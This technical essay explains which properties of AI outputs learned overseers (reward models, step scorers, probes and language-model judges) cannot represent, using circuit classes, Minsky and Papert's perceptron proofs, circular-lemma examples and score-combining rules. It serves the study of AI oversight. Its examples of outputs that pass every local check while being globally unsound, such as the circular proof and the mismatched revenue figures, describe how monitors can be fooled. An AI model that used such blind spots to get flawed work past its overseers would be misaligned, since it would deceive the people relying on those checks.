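# Which properties of AI outputs learned overseers cannot represent

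## What it means for an overseer to be unable to represent a property

A learned overseer is a trained model that judges another model's output. Companies that build language models use overseers to choose among candidate answers and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model is trained on scores for its attempts. Some also use them to catch misuse of deployed systems. An overseer can give a wrong verdict for ordinary reasons, such as too little training data, or because no setting of its weights would produce the right one. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved such a limit for simple networks that add up local evidence, which cannot tell whether a drawing is all in one piece. Complexity theorists have since found limits for the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models.

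### Four kinds of overseer

A *scalar reward model* maps a prompt and a response to one number. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. A language model turns the prompt $x$ and the response $y$ into a list of numbers $h_{x,y}$, the hidden representation, and the reward is the inner product $r(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle$ with a learned list of weights $u$. Training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, a preferred one $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, and minimizes $-\ln \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so the model has no built-in line between acceptable and unacceptable responses, and anyone who wants a yes-or-no verdict has to pick a cut-off.

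A *step scorer*, which the literature calls a process reward model, scores each step in an output divided into steps, and a fixed rule, such as taking the minimum, then combines the scores. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, contrast this with outcome reward models, which judge only final answers. How much of the output the model receives when it scores a step matters a good deal. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, point out that standard sequential checking tests whether the problem and the steps already accepted support the current step, without considering later steps.

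A *probe* takes as input the hidden states that the monitored model has already computed, one list of numbers per token (a word or piece of a word), rather than text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest one computes a weighted sum of each hidden state $x_j$, using the same learned weights $w$ for every token. It then averages these sums over the $n$ tokens, giving $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} w^\top x_j$, and raises a flag when the average passes a threshold. The probe they selected cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. They monitored prompts and left outputs for future work, but the same calculation would apply to outputs.

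A *language-model judge* reads the prompt, the output and some instructions, sometimes with a reference answer, and writes text from which a program extracts the verdict. *SLMJury* (2026) compares judges limited to 10 tokens, enough for a one-word verdict, with judges allowed 8,192 tokens, enough to reason step by step first. A model that writes out its reasoning and reads it back can do many more operations in sequence than a model that answers immediately.

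The names do not always reflect this difference. Razin and colleagues mention a variant of the reward model that asks a language model whether the response is good and uses the probability of the word "Yes" as the reward. Although this variant resembles a judge, it computes the reward in a *single pass*, one run through the network's layers, without generating any text first. In terms of what it can compute, it therefore belongs with the scalar reward models.

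### A document in which every step is right

An *output property* is a yes-or-no function of the complete output, such as "this plan reaches its goal". A property is *local* if checking small parts of the output separately is enough to determine it, as with "every line of this poem has ten syllables". It is *global* if it depends on how distant parts fit together. A global property can still be easy to check. For example, whether a text contains as many closing brackets as opening ones depends on the whole text, but a counter is enough to determine it.

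A harder global property concerns documents made of lemmas, the intermediate results from which mathematicians build a proof. Let $n$ be any integer, and consider this one:

| Lemma | Statement | Argument | Does the statement follow from the cited lemma? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $n$ is even | By Lemma 2, $n+1$ is odd. Subtract 1. | Yes |
| 2 | $n+1$ is odd | By Lemma 3, $n+2$ is even. Subtract 1. | Yes |
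| 3 | $n+2$ is even | By Lemma 4, $n+3$ is odd. Subtract 1. | Yes |
| 4 | $n+3$ is odd | By Lemma 1, $n$ is even. Add 3. | Yes |

The document passes every local check but proves nothing, since all four statements are false when $n = 7$. A reader can spot the flaw because four lemmas fit on one page. With four hundred lemmas in scrambled order, a reader would see only sound steps on any one page.

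A loop invalidates a proof because of how proofs are defined. In the standard definition, given in *DAG-Math* (2025), a proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule of inference. If we draw an arrow from each premise to what follows from it, every arrow points forward in the sequence, so no chain of arrows can return to its start. Software that checks proofs checks for loops separately from individual steps. The verifier in *Generative Logic* (2025) has validators for 37 kinds of proof step and also tests that the dependencies between theorems contain no cycle. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system of many AI agents for mathematical research that similarly checks informal proofs in two stages. After reviews of the individual parts, a further review covers the assembled document as a single argument, because individually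 plausible sections may still fail as a proof.

An overseer that checks the four lemmas one at a time accepts a document it should reject, which is a *false acceptance*. The opposite error, rejecting an output that has the desired property, is a *false rejection*. The two need separate counts because an overseer that accepts everything never makes a false rejection, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show which error an overseer tends to make. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models judge 888 model-written proofs that experts had already marked. On verdicts alone, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly rejected 3.6% of the valid proofs and wrongly accepted 62.1% of the invalid ones, while GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting wrongly rejected 21.1% and wrongly accepted 26.7%.

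Checking for circularity can also lead an overseer to reject sound arguments, because some of them look circular. Park (2026), in *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments*, draws an arrow from one statement to another only when the argument uses the first to justify the second; a passing mention does not count. Under that rule, two papers can cite each other without any circular proof, because a theorem that one borrows from the other may not depend on the borrowing paper's results. Induction is not circular either, because it derives the next case from a temporary assumption about an earlier case and never assumes the whole theorem. *DAG-Math* explains that proof by contradiction is also not circular, because the argument assumes the opposite of the conclusion, derives a contradiction, and then discards the assumption.

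### Why the length has to grow

An architecture *represents* an output property if some setting of its weights computes the property at every output length considered. The range of lengths matters because a large enough network can compute any yes-or-no property of outputs of a single fixed length. If every output is exactly 300 bits long, for example, the network only needs to contain a table with one row per possible output. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) make this point about circuits in *Ceiling of a Task*, so they fix the circuit's depth and the rate at which its size may grow before they consider any particular length. The table is useless in practice because it has $2^{300}$ rows, about $2 \times 10^{90}$, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

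The question, then, is what happens as outputs get longer while the network's number of layers stays fixed and its size grows at most polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the output length.

Every real overseer has a maximum input length, which gives some reason to doubt that theorems about growing length apply in practice. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, give 256,000 tokens as an example of such a cap, but they don't count length among a transformer's parameters because the same transformer can process inputs of any length. Theorems about growing length don't give the length at which a particular overseer starts to fail, and that length could exceed any document anyone writes. For some tasks, though, it is short. When He and colleagues trained small transformers to multiply out sequences of 8 to 128 symmetry operations, accuracy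 without written reasoning stayed high only up to a certain length and then collapsed. That length grew with the number of layers.

The definition also requires an architecture to judge every output correctly, so a proof that it cannot represent a property guarantees only that it misjudges some outputs, not how many. For shallow networks, He and colleagues distinguish tasks where the network may still succeed almost always, tasks where it fails on a fixed fraction of inputs, and tasks where it does no better than guessing.

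### Four failures that look alike

An overseer that gives wrong verdicts on long outputs may be suffering from any of four troubles, and they call for different remedies.

An overseer's architecture may be unable to represent the property. One example is parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. A transformer that stores each of its numbers in a constant number of bits, however long the string, cannot compute parity, and more training data would not help. He et al. show that its accuracy on random strings falls toward 50% as the strings get longer.

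In other cases, suitable weights exist but training does not find them. Parity is an example of this too, under different assumptions about the network. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) lists a 2022 construction by Chiang and Cholak of a transformer that recognizes parity. It also reports 2020 experiments by Bhattamishra and colleagues in which trained transformers failed to learn parity on strings of only 2 to 50 symbols.

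An overseer may instead have learned a check that works only on short outputs. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Training on long prompts gave results similar to those of their improved probe designs, but at more than ten times the training cost. Since training on longer prompts helped, the poor performance was at least partly due to the short training examples.

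Finally, there may be no efficient program for checking the property. A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip through a network of points that visits each point exactly once. Checking a proposed trip is easy, and Razin and colleagues trained reward models, built on a language model with a billion parameters, that told true cycles from false ones with at least 98% accuracy on test examples. But unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, no efficient program can decide for every network whether such a cycle exists. An overseer that has to confirm the sentence "this network has no such round trip" without any other information faces that problem, and a better architecture will not solve it.

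It takes experiments to tell whether a network is too weak to represent a property or just wasn't trained well enough. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) trained small transformers to imitate a search procedure wrapped around a model of the same size. Varying the amount of data, the mix of examples and the length of training never closed the gap between the imitator and the procedure, but making the imitator larger did. This suggests that the smaller networks were too weak for the job, but doesn't prove it, because larger networks are often easier to train as well.

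### Circuits and the ladder of classes

Complexity theorists use circuits to describe precisely what a fixed number of layers can do. A circuit is a set of gates connected by one-way wires that never form a loop. It takes bits as input, each gate computes a simple function of the bits that reach it, and one gate outputs the answer. An AND gate outputs 1 when all its inputs are 1, an OR gate when at least one is, and a NOT gate flips a single bit. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half its inputs are 1. The *size* of a circuit is the number of gates. Its *depth* is the length of the longest path from an input to the answer, which is the number of operations that have to happen one after another. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a property of AI outputs of all lengths needs a family of circuits, one for each length.

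The depth needed to compute parity depends on the choice of gates. Combining $n$ bits two at a time takes $n-1$ rounds in a chain, or about $\log_2 n$ rounds in a balanced tree, which is 3 for eight bits. With majority gates, a constant number of rounds is enough. A majority gate whose input is padded with fixed zeros or ones can test whether the string has at least $k$ ones, so one layer can run that test for every $k$ at once. The string has an odd number of ones exactly when, for some odd $k$, the test for $k$ succeeds and the test for $k+1$ fails.

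The six classes below are listed from weakest to strongest. All the circuits have size polynomial in $n$, the length of the input. The definitions and most of the examples come from Strobl et al. and He et al.

| Class | Computation | Example problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AC0 | Circuits of constant depth, with NOT gates and with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs | Adding two $n$-bit numbers |
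| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates | Parity |
| NC1 | AND, OR and NOT gates with at most two inputs each, in depth proportional to $\log n$ | Finding the value of a formula such as (1 AND 0) OR (NOT 0) |
| L | Programs whose working memory is proportional to $\log n$ bits | Deciding whether two points in a network of two-way roads are connected |
| NL | The same memory, plus guessing: the answer is yes if some series of guesses leads to yes | Deciding whether a route exists in a network of one-way roads |
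| P | Programs whose running time is polynomial in $n$ | Deciding whether a given context-free grammar generates a given sentence |

A program in L has very little memory, only logarithmic in the length of its input. In a document of a million lemmas, the number of a lemma takes 20 bits, so the program can store a few positions in the document but not a list of every position it has visited.

Each class in the table contains the ones above it, but for the most part we don't know whether it contains anything more. TC0 is provably larger than AC0, because it contains parity and majority and AC0 does not, but Kolaitis and Sengupta note that even whether TC0 equals P remains open. This gap complicates the study of overseers because, under the usual assumptions about numerical precision, a single pass of a transformer can compute only functions in TC0.

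### Finding the loop

The problem of detecting circular lemmas is in NL on this ladder. Suppose we draw a point for each lemma and an arrow from each cited lemma to the lemma that uses it. The document contains a loop exactly when, for some arrow from $u$ to $v$, a path of arrows leads from $v$ back to $u$. In the four-lemma document, one arrow runs from Lemma 2 to Lemma 1, and the path back runs from 1 to 4 to 3 to 2. Finding a loop therefore means checking, for each arrow, whether one point can reach another, which is the one-way-road problem that complexity theorists call directed reachability. An NL program can find a loop by guessing a starting lemma and then guessing arrows that lead back to it, storing only the start, the current lemma and a step count.

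The translation also works in the other direction. To find out whether a path leads from $s$ to $t$ in a network of $N$ points, stack $N+1$ copies of the points in layers. For every arrow from $u$ to $v$ in the original, draw an arrow from $u$ in each layer to $v$ in the next. Also draw an arrow from each point to its own copy in the next layer. All arrows now lead upward, so the stack has no loop. Then add one arrow from $t$ in the top layer down to $s$ in the bottom layer. Any loop has to use that arrow, so a loop exists exactly when the original network has a path from $s$ to $t$.

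Loop-finding is therefore as hard as directed reachability, which *Graph Homomorphisms and Universal Algebra* (2026) describes as a central complete problem for NL, meaning that every other problem in NL can be translated into it. Confirming that a document has no loop is also in NL, because the class is closed under swapping yes and no answers. Checking a single arrow is a table lookup, which Gai and colleagues place in AC0. If NL is not contained in TC0, as most complexity theorists believe, then a network can answer every question of the form "does this lemma use that one?", but no choice of weights lets it combine the answers to detect a loop in a single pass.

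By contrast, an ordinary program given the list of citations can find a loop in time proportional to the total number of lemmas and citations. If the author had numbered the lemmas so that each cited only lower-numbered ones, there could be no loop.

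## Why sums of local evidence cannot detect connectedness

Minsky and Papert studied the problem faced by the overseer that checks lemmas one at a time, but with pictures instead of proofs. Their model is simple enough that they could prove what it can and can't do, first in the report *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967) and then in the book *Perceptrons* (1969, expanded in 1988).

A picture here is a grid of $n$ squares, each black or white. A machine applies a collection of tests $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \dots$ to the picture $X$. Each test reads some of the squares and outputs 0 or 1, and the machine accepts the picture when a weighted sum of the outputs passes a threshold:

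$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,\varphi_i(X) > \theta.$$

The weights can be any real numbers, and a test can be any function of the squares it reads. Minsky and Papert called such machines perceptrons, after the learning machines Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. An overseer that scores each step of an argument separately and adds the scores has the same form.

The training rule for Rosenblatt's machines finds suitable weights whenever they exist. If a machine keeps failing however long it trains, then no choice of weights would make its tests sufficient for the task. Minsky and Papert remarked that nobody had worked out which patterns have suitable weights.

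If the tests are unrestricted, the question is trivial, because a single test could read the whole picture and output the answer. Minsky and Papert considered two restrictions. In a *diameter-limited* machine, each test reads only squares inside a window no wider than some distance $D$. In an *order-limited* machine, each test reads at most $k$ squares, which can be anywhere in the picture.

### The four-figure argument

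Diameter-limited machines can recognize some properties of whole pictures. To accept only blank pictures, a machine uses windows that cover the grid. Each test outputs 1 if its window contains any black, and the machine rejects the picture if the total is above zero. This works because every picture it should reject has a flaw that a single window can reveal. A machine can also come close to recognizing only triangles. Some tests count corners, and others, with an enormous weight, detect anything (such as the loose end of a line) that isn't blank space, solid black, a line or a corner. The machine accepts if the total is below four, which happens only when the picture is a triangle or blank.

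A disconnected picture need not have any such flaw. Consider these four:

```
     A              B              C              D
 ##########     ##########     ##########     ##########
 #........#     ..........     #.........     .........#
 ##########     ##########     ##########     ##########
 ..........     #........#     .........#     #.........
 ##########     ##########     ##########     ##########
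```

Each picture has three long bars, with one link at the left end and one at the right. Each link joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one. In A and B, both links go to the same bar, so the third bar is separate and the picture is in two pieces. In C and D, the links go to different bars, so all three bars are connected.

Now make the bars so long that no test can read squares from both ends. Take any test that doesn't reach the right end. Its output depends only on the left link, which goes up in A and C and down in B and D, so $\varphi(A) = \varphi(C)$ and $\varphi(B) = \varphi(D)$. For a test that doesn't reach the left end, the same reasoning gives $\varphi(A) = \varphi(D)$ and $\varphi(B) = \varphi(C)$. In both cases

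$$\varphi(A) + \varphi(B) = \varphi(C) + \varphi(D).$$

Multiplying each of these equations by the weight of its test and adding them all up gives $S(A) + S(B) = S(C) + S(D)$, where $S(X)$ is the machine's total on picture $X$. To detect connectedness, the machine must have $S(A)$ and $S(B)$ at most $\theta$, so the left side is at most $2\theta$. It must also have $S(C)$ and $S(D)$ above $\theta$, so the right side is more than $2\theta$. These can't both be true, so every machine that adds up local evidence this way gets at least one of the four pictures wrong.

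The proof holds for any number of tests, whatever they compute and wherever the weights came from. If the windows are wider, the same proof works with longer bars. The problem remains if we drop the threshold and use the total as a score for ranking pictures, as one would with a reward model. Rearranging the equation gives $S(C) - S(A) = S(B) - S(D)$, so if the machine scores connected C above disconnected A by some margin, it scores disconnected B above connected D by the same margin.

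The same argument shows that sums of local evidence cannot recognize pictures with exactly one black square, a task that looks much easier. The four pictures are now a blank one, one with a black square on the left, one with a black square on the right, and one with both. The totals for the first and last pictures have the same sum as the totals for the middle two, so no threshold can accept only the middle two.

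### Order, and why parity has the highest one possible

The four-figure argument fails if a test can read two squares that are far apart. A single test that outputs 1 when exactly one of the two upper link positions is black separates C and D from A and B. Minsky and Papert came to think that restricting the distance between squares was less interesting than asking how many squares a test has to read at once.

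They defined the *order* of a property as the smallest $k$ for which some weighted sum of tests, each reading at most $k$ squares, computes the property when compared with a threshold. "More than half the squares are black" has order 1, and "exactly $M$ squares are black" has order 2. If $m$ is the number of black squares, the second property holds exactly when $-(m-M)^2 \ge 0$. Expanding the square gives an $m^2$ term, which equals $m$ plus twice the number of pairs of black squares, and tests that read two squares can count those pairs.

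Several geometric properties also have low order. A solid figure is convex if no two of its points have a midpoint outside it, so tests that read three squares are enough. Tests that read three squares can also recognize the outline of a square, and tests that read four can recognize the outline of a circle. Minsky and Papert warned against reading much into these examples. For a picture of $n$ squares, a sum of order $k$ may need about $n^k$ tests, or $10^{18}$ for convexity in a picture of a million squares. The thresholds don't tolerate noise, and a slight change in the definition of the pattern can make the method fail.

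Parity (here, whether the number of black squares is odd) has order $n$, which means at least one test has to depend on every square in the picture. The proof turns a question about weighted sums into one about a polynomial in one variable, and most of the other results use the same trick.

We first simplify the tests. Let $x_i = 1$ if square $i$ is black and $0$ if it is white. A *mask* is a test that outputs 1 when every square in some fixed set is black, so it is a product such as $x_1 x_4 x_7$. Any test that reads $k$ squares is a weighted sum of masks on those squares. To see this, we can write each pattern the test accepts as a product, with a factor $x_i$ for each black square and $1 - x_i$ for each white one, then add these products and multiply out. So if parity has order $k$, a weighted sum of masks of at most $k$ squares computes it.

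Next, we average the inequalities over all $n!$ permutations of the squares. Shuffling a picture's squares doesn't change how many are black, so the sum must also classify every shuffled version correctly. The averaged sum therefore still classifies every picture correctly, but it gives all masks of the same size the same weight, say $\beta_j$ for masks of $j$ squares.

A picture with $m$ black squares satisfies exactly $\binom{m}{j}$ masks of size $j$, and $\binom{m}{j}$ is a polynomial of degree $j$ in $m$. The averaged sum, with the threshold moved to the left side, is therefore

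$$P(m) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \binom{m}{1} + \dots + \beta_k \binom{m}{k},$$

a polynomial of degree at most $k$. It has to be positive when $m$ is odd and not when $m$ is even. (A tiny shift of the threshold makes it strictly negative for even $m$.) As $m$ runs from $0$ to $n$, it changes sign $n$ times, and it crosses zero each time. A polynomial of degree $k$ has at most $k$ zeros, so $k \ge n$. No property has order above $n$, since masks of all sizes can express anything, and so the order of parity is exactly $n$.

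Masks of every size make parity possible to compute, but not practical. Suppose the total must exceed 2 for odd pictures and stay below 0 for even ones. Minsky and Papert showed that, for every size $j$, some mask of $j$ squares needs a weight larger than $2^j$ in magnitude. To learn the largest weight, Rosenblatt's training rule would need at least $2^n$ presentations of the all-black picture alone.

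### From full rows to connected pictures

To apply the averaging trick to connectedness, Minsky and Papert looked at pictures made of horizontal rows. Rows 1, 3, 5 and so on are entirely black, and the gap rows between them can have any pattern. Two squares count as adjacent if they share an edge. The picture is connected exactly when every gap row contains at least one black square.

Suppose a grid of 28 squares has three gap rows of four squares each. In one picture the gap rows contain 4, 1 and 1 black squares, and in another they contain 3, 3 and 0. Only the first is connected. Both pictures have 6 black squares in their gap rows, 6 pairs of these squares that share a row, and 9 pairs that don't. Once averaged over all ways of swapping gap rows and shuffling squares within them, a sum of order 2 can depend only on these three counts, so it gives both pictures the same total. Connectedness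 on this grid therefore has order at least 3.

For the general case, take $m$ gap rows of $4m^2$ squares each, and suppose a sum of order $k$ detects connectedness. Average over shuffles within each gap row. The sum becomes a polynomial $Q(x_1, \dots, x_m)$ of degree at most $k$, where $x_i$ is the number of black squares in gap row $i$, and $Q$ is positive exactly when every $x_i$ is at least 1. Now choose the counts by the rule

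$$x_i = \bigl(t - (2i-1)\bigr)^2, \qquad t = 0, 1, \dots, 2m.$$

The counts never exceed $(2m-1)^2$, so they fit in the rows. When $t$ is even, no count is zero and $Q$ is positive. When $t$ is odd, exactly one count is zero and $Q$ isn't positive. $Q$ is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $2k$, and it changes sign $2m$ times, so $k \ge m$.

With ten gap rows, the picture has 21 rows of 400 squares, and at least one test must read ten squares at once. There are about $5 \times 10^{32}$ ways to pick ten squares from such a picture. With $m$ gap rows, the construction uses about $8m^3$ squares, so the order of connectedness grows at least as fast as the cube root of $n$, the number of squares, up to a constant factor. While the 1967 report was in press, Minsky and Papert improved this bound to the square root of $n$, again up to a constant factor. For a picture of a million squares, that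 means tests that read roughly a thousand squares each.

David Huffman suggested a more direct route from parity to connectedness. The four pictures above illustrate the idea. C and D are connected because their two links disagree, so deciding whether the picture is connected means finding the parity of two bits. Huffman designed a wiring diagram with any number of switches that is in one piece exactly when an even number of them are on. A machine that detects connectedness could therefore compute the parity of the switches, so its order is at least the number of switches. The diagram needs about $2^s$ squares for $s$ switches, so it only proves that the order grows at least as fast as $\log n$. If the picture wraps around at its edges like the surface of a doughnut, a much more compact diagram exists, and the order is then proportional to $n$.

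For pictures of any one fixed size, the machine could still detect connectedness with a lookup table that has a separate test for each connected picture, as Wang (2000) notes in *On Connectedness*.

### What small windows can count

There is one topological quantity that small windows compute perfectly. The *Euler number* of a picture is the number of its connected pieces minus the number of its holes. On a grid, it equals

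$$(\text{black squares}) - (\text{adjacent black pairs}) + (\text{all-black } 2 \times 2 \text{ blocks}).$$

A single black square gives $1 - 0 + 0 = 1$. A ring of eight squares around a white one gives $8 - 8 + 0 = 0$, which is one piece minus one hole. Each test in this sum depends on at most four squares, all within a $2 \times 2$ window, so both kinds of restricted machine can compute any condition of the form "the Euler number is at least 3".

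Local counting gives the Euler number, which is the number of pieces minus the number of holes, but it cannot give either number alone. All four pictures in the four-figure argument have Euler number 1, although A and B have two pieces and one hole, while C and D have one piece and no holes.

A property is topological if stretching and bending a picture, without tearing it or joining parts together, never changes whether the property holds. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert proved that a topological property whose order stays bounded as pictures grow can depend only on the Euler number (blank pictures aside). A solid disc has the same Euler number as a ring with a separate solid disc beside it, so any such property holds for both pictures or for neither. "Is connected" and "has a hole" each hold for only one of the two, so neither has bounded order. Convexity can have bounded order only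 because it isn't topological.

The theorem also suggests a workaround. If a picture is guaranteed to have no holes, its Euler number is the number of its pieces, so small windows are enough to tell whether it is connected. The machine can't check this, so the guarantee has to come from elsewhere.

### Requiring two easy properties at once

Two properties can each be easy for a weighted sum to represent even when requiring both is hard. Suppose an overseer runs many yes-or-no checks on each half of a document. "Most checks on the first half pass" has order 1, and so does "most checks on the second half pass". The *AND/OR theorem* implies that the order of "both hold" grows without limit as the number of checks increases, as does the order of "at least one holds".

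Surprisingly, "exactly one of them holds" has order at most 2. If the two properties are $S_1 > \theta_1$ and $S_2 > \theta_2$, and the thresholds avoid exact ties, then exactly one holds when the product $(S_1 - \theta_1)(S_2 - \theta_2)$ is negative. Both sums have order 1, so multiplying them produces masks of at most two squares.

In *The AND/OR Theorem for Perceptrons*, Bruce and Easdown (1992) found and repaired a gap in Minsky and Papert's proof. The original argument produced a pair of order-1 properties whose conjunction (both hold) has high order, and a similar argument produced a pair whose disjunction (at least one holds) has high order. But the theorem requires a single pair whose conjunction and disjunction both have high order, and nothing ensured that the two pairs were the same. Bruce and Easdown used the pair in the document example, with $2N$ checks on each half and the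 property that more than $N$ of them pass.

Their proof again starts with averaging. Let $x$ be the number of passes in the first half minus $N$, and let $y$ be the same for the second half. Suppose the conjunction had order at most $k$ for every $N$. Then for each $N$ there would be a polynomial in $x$ and $y$, of degree at most $k$, that is positive exactly when $x$ and $y are both positive, for all whole numbers $x$ and $y$ between $-N$ and $N$. We can scale each polynomial so that the squares of its coefficients add up to 1. As $N$ grows, some subsequence converges to a nonzero polynomial $Q(x, y)$ that is never negative when $x$ and $y$ are both positive whole numbers, and never positive at any other pair of whole numbers.

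No such $Q$ exists. Any candidate can be written as $y^d q(x)$ plus terms with lower powers of $y$, where $q$ isn't identically zero. For a fixed positive $x$ with $q(x) \neq 0$, $Q$ has to go from negative to positive as $y$ goes from very negative to very positive, so $d$ is odd. For a fixed negative $x$ with $q(x) \neq 0$, $Q$ therefore also has opposite signs at the two extremes of $y$, so it is positive at one of them, which is not allowed. For the disjunction, the same argument works with the two choices of $x$ swapped. Bruce and Easdown extended the result to any number of such properties, combined one after another with any mixture of "and" and "or".

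At least in this example, the problem is easy to fix with two separate machines, one for each half, and a third that accepts when both of the others do. This requires a second layer of thresholds, which a single weighted sum doesn't have.

### Threshold degree

The order of a property is now usually called its *threshold degree*, as in the title of *Almost every Boolean function has central threshold degree* (2026). Masks are products of variables, so a weighted sum of masks of at most $k$ squares is a polynomial of degree at most $k$. The threshold degree of a property is the least degree of a polynomial that is positive on the inputs that have the property and not positive on the rest. The yes-or-no function defined by such a polynomial is called a polynomial threshold function.

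A recent theorem connects threshold degree to how easily a property's answer flips. The *average sensitivity* of a property (also called its total influence) is the average, over random inputs of $n$ bits, of the number of bits whose flipping would change the answer. For parity it is $n$, because flipping any bit changes the answer. For a majority vote among about 10,000 bits it is only about 80, because a single bit matters only when the vote is nearly tied. In 1994 Gotsman and Linial conjectured a precise upper bound on the average sensitivity of properties of threshold degree $d$. Counterexamples ruled out that bound but not a weaker version, that average sensitivity is at most a constant times $d\sqrt{n}$. In January 2026 *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) still described the weaker version as a long-standing conjecture. *Optimal bound for the polynomial Littlewood-Offord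 problem* (Grebennikov, 2026) reports that OpenAI proved it that October. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the company's mathematical results, the proof came from an unreleased internal model.

The theorem also implies that any property with average sensitivity $s$ must have order at least a constant times $s/\sqrt{n}$. For parity, this lower bound is about $\sqrt{n}$, which is much weaker than Minsky and Papert's exact answer, but the bound also applies to properties without parity's symmetry.

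Average sensitivity is not a useful measure for connectedness, however. A large random picture almost certainly contains many isolated black squares, so it is disconnected and no single flip will connect it. The average sensitivity of connectedness is therefore close to zero. Random inputs are also a poor test of overseers, because an overseer that rejects every picture would be right on nearly all random pictures but useless on pictures like C and D.

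### More layers and more steps

These theorems all apply to a single weighted sum of restricted tests, not to networks with more layers. Minsky and Papert also considered a machine, built by Augusto Gamba, in which each test is a thresholded weighted sum over the entire picture. It computes parity with about $n$ tests and handles the AND/OR example with two. Minsky and Papert were sure it would still be bad at detecting connectedness, and conjectured that it would need a number of tests approaching the number of closed curves one can draw in the grid. They couldn't prove this, because bounds on order don't help when every test reads the whole picture, and they found no way to apply the averaging trick to the weights inside the tests.

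In 2000 Wang still knew of no general theorem for networks with several layers, though he expected them to fail in practice because training could cover only a tiny share of the possible pictures. Minsky later guessed that such networks would need about as many layers as the picture has points, far more than they actually need.

The theorems don't apply directly to most language-model overseers either. A probe that averages $w^\top x_j$ over the tokens of a text has the form of a perceptron with one test per token, but its tests aren't local, because the transformer that produces each hidden state $x_j$ has already combined information from many parts of the text. Any limit on such a probe has to come from the limits of the transformer.

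Connectedness is not hard for an ordinary program to detect. Minsky and Papert gave a short program that works for reasonably regular figures. It scans the squares in a fixed order until it finds a black one, then continues. Each time it later passes from a white square to a black one, it pauses the scan and follows the boundary it has just reached. If the boundary leads to a square earlier in the order, the black square belongs to a piece already found, and the scan resumes. If the program gets back to where it began following the boundary without reaching an earlier square, it has found a second piece and reports that the figure is disconnected. If the scan reaches the end, the figure is connected.

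The program checks each boundary point at most three times and needs to store only two positions, where the scan stopped and where the walk has reached. For a picture of a million squares, that takes about 40 bits of memory. However, the program must be able to take steps in sequence, with each step depending on the result of the last.

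## Overseers that combine scores of separate parts

Minsky and Papert's theorems also apply to a step scorer if its network reads only the part it is scoring, but most real step scorers read more than that.

### Scores and the rules that combine them

In *VersaPRM* (2025), each of an output's $k$ steps gets a score between 0 and 1 for whether it is correct and follows from the steps before it. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, write the usual score for step $t$ as

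$$r_t = f_\theta(s_t \mid q, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}),$$

where $q$ is the question. The network $f_\theta$ reads the question, all the earlier steps and the step itself, but nothing that comes later.

The rule an overseer uses to combine scores can change which solution it prefers. Suppose it has to choose between two solutions. The short one has 5 steps that each score 0.9. The long one has 20 steps, where one step in the middle scores 0.5 and the other 19 each score 0.98.

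| Rule | Short solution | Long solution | Rule prefers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 4.5 | 19.1 | Long |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.96 | Long |
| Product | 0.59 | 0.34 | Short |
| Geometric mean (the $k$th root of the product) | 0.90 | 0.95 | Long |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.50 | Short |
| Last score | 0.90 | 0.98 | Long |

How to combine the scores depends on what they mean. According to *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the product and the minimum suit scores that estimate the probability that a single step is correct. Many scorers instead learn from Monte Carlo estimates, which are made by sampling continuations from each step and counting how many reach the right answer. Such a score already reflects the earlier steps, so multiplying the scores counts the same evidence repeatedly, and using the last score works better. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*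 (2024) similarly reports that the last score did poorly for scorers trained on human labels and much better for scorers trained on automatic ones.

Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, measured the effect of the combining rule with the solutions and scoring models held fixed. For each maths problem, Zheng took 32 solutions, replaced one with a copy of another that had a step deleted, and checked whether the overseer's choice changed. It changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean for all 14 pairings of a scoring model with a benchmark, by 9.6 percentage points on average. Deleting a step removes a factor below 1, so the product rises unless the other scores fall, even if the deletion leaves a gap in the argument. Accuracy on final answers can hide such differences. With one scorer from the Qwen family, the two rules chose different solutions to 216 of 500 problems, but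 the product got 372 answers right and the geometric mean 369.

### A report that states a figure twice

Suppose a company report gives the year's revenue on its first page and again on its last, and is sound only if the two figures agree. Each figure is either 4 or 5 million, and the rest of the text is fixed. $(4,5)$ denotes the version with 4 million on the first page and 5 million on the last. The overseer should accept $(4,4)$ and $(5,5)$ and reject $(4,5)$ and $(5,4)$.

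Suppose also that the overseer scores windows of text and that no window contains both figures. Each score then depends on the first figure, on the last figure, or on neither, so the sum of the scores has the form $S(x,y) = f(x) + g(y)$. It follows that

$$S(4,4) + S(5,5) = S(4,5) + S(5,4),$$

because both sides equal $f(4)+f(5)+g(4)+g(5)$. As in the four-figure proof, no threshold can accept both versions on the left and reject both on the right. The mean fails too, since all four versions have the same number of windows. So does the product, provided no score is negative, because the same equation holds with multiplication in place of addition.

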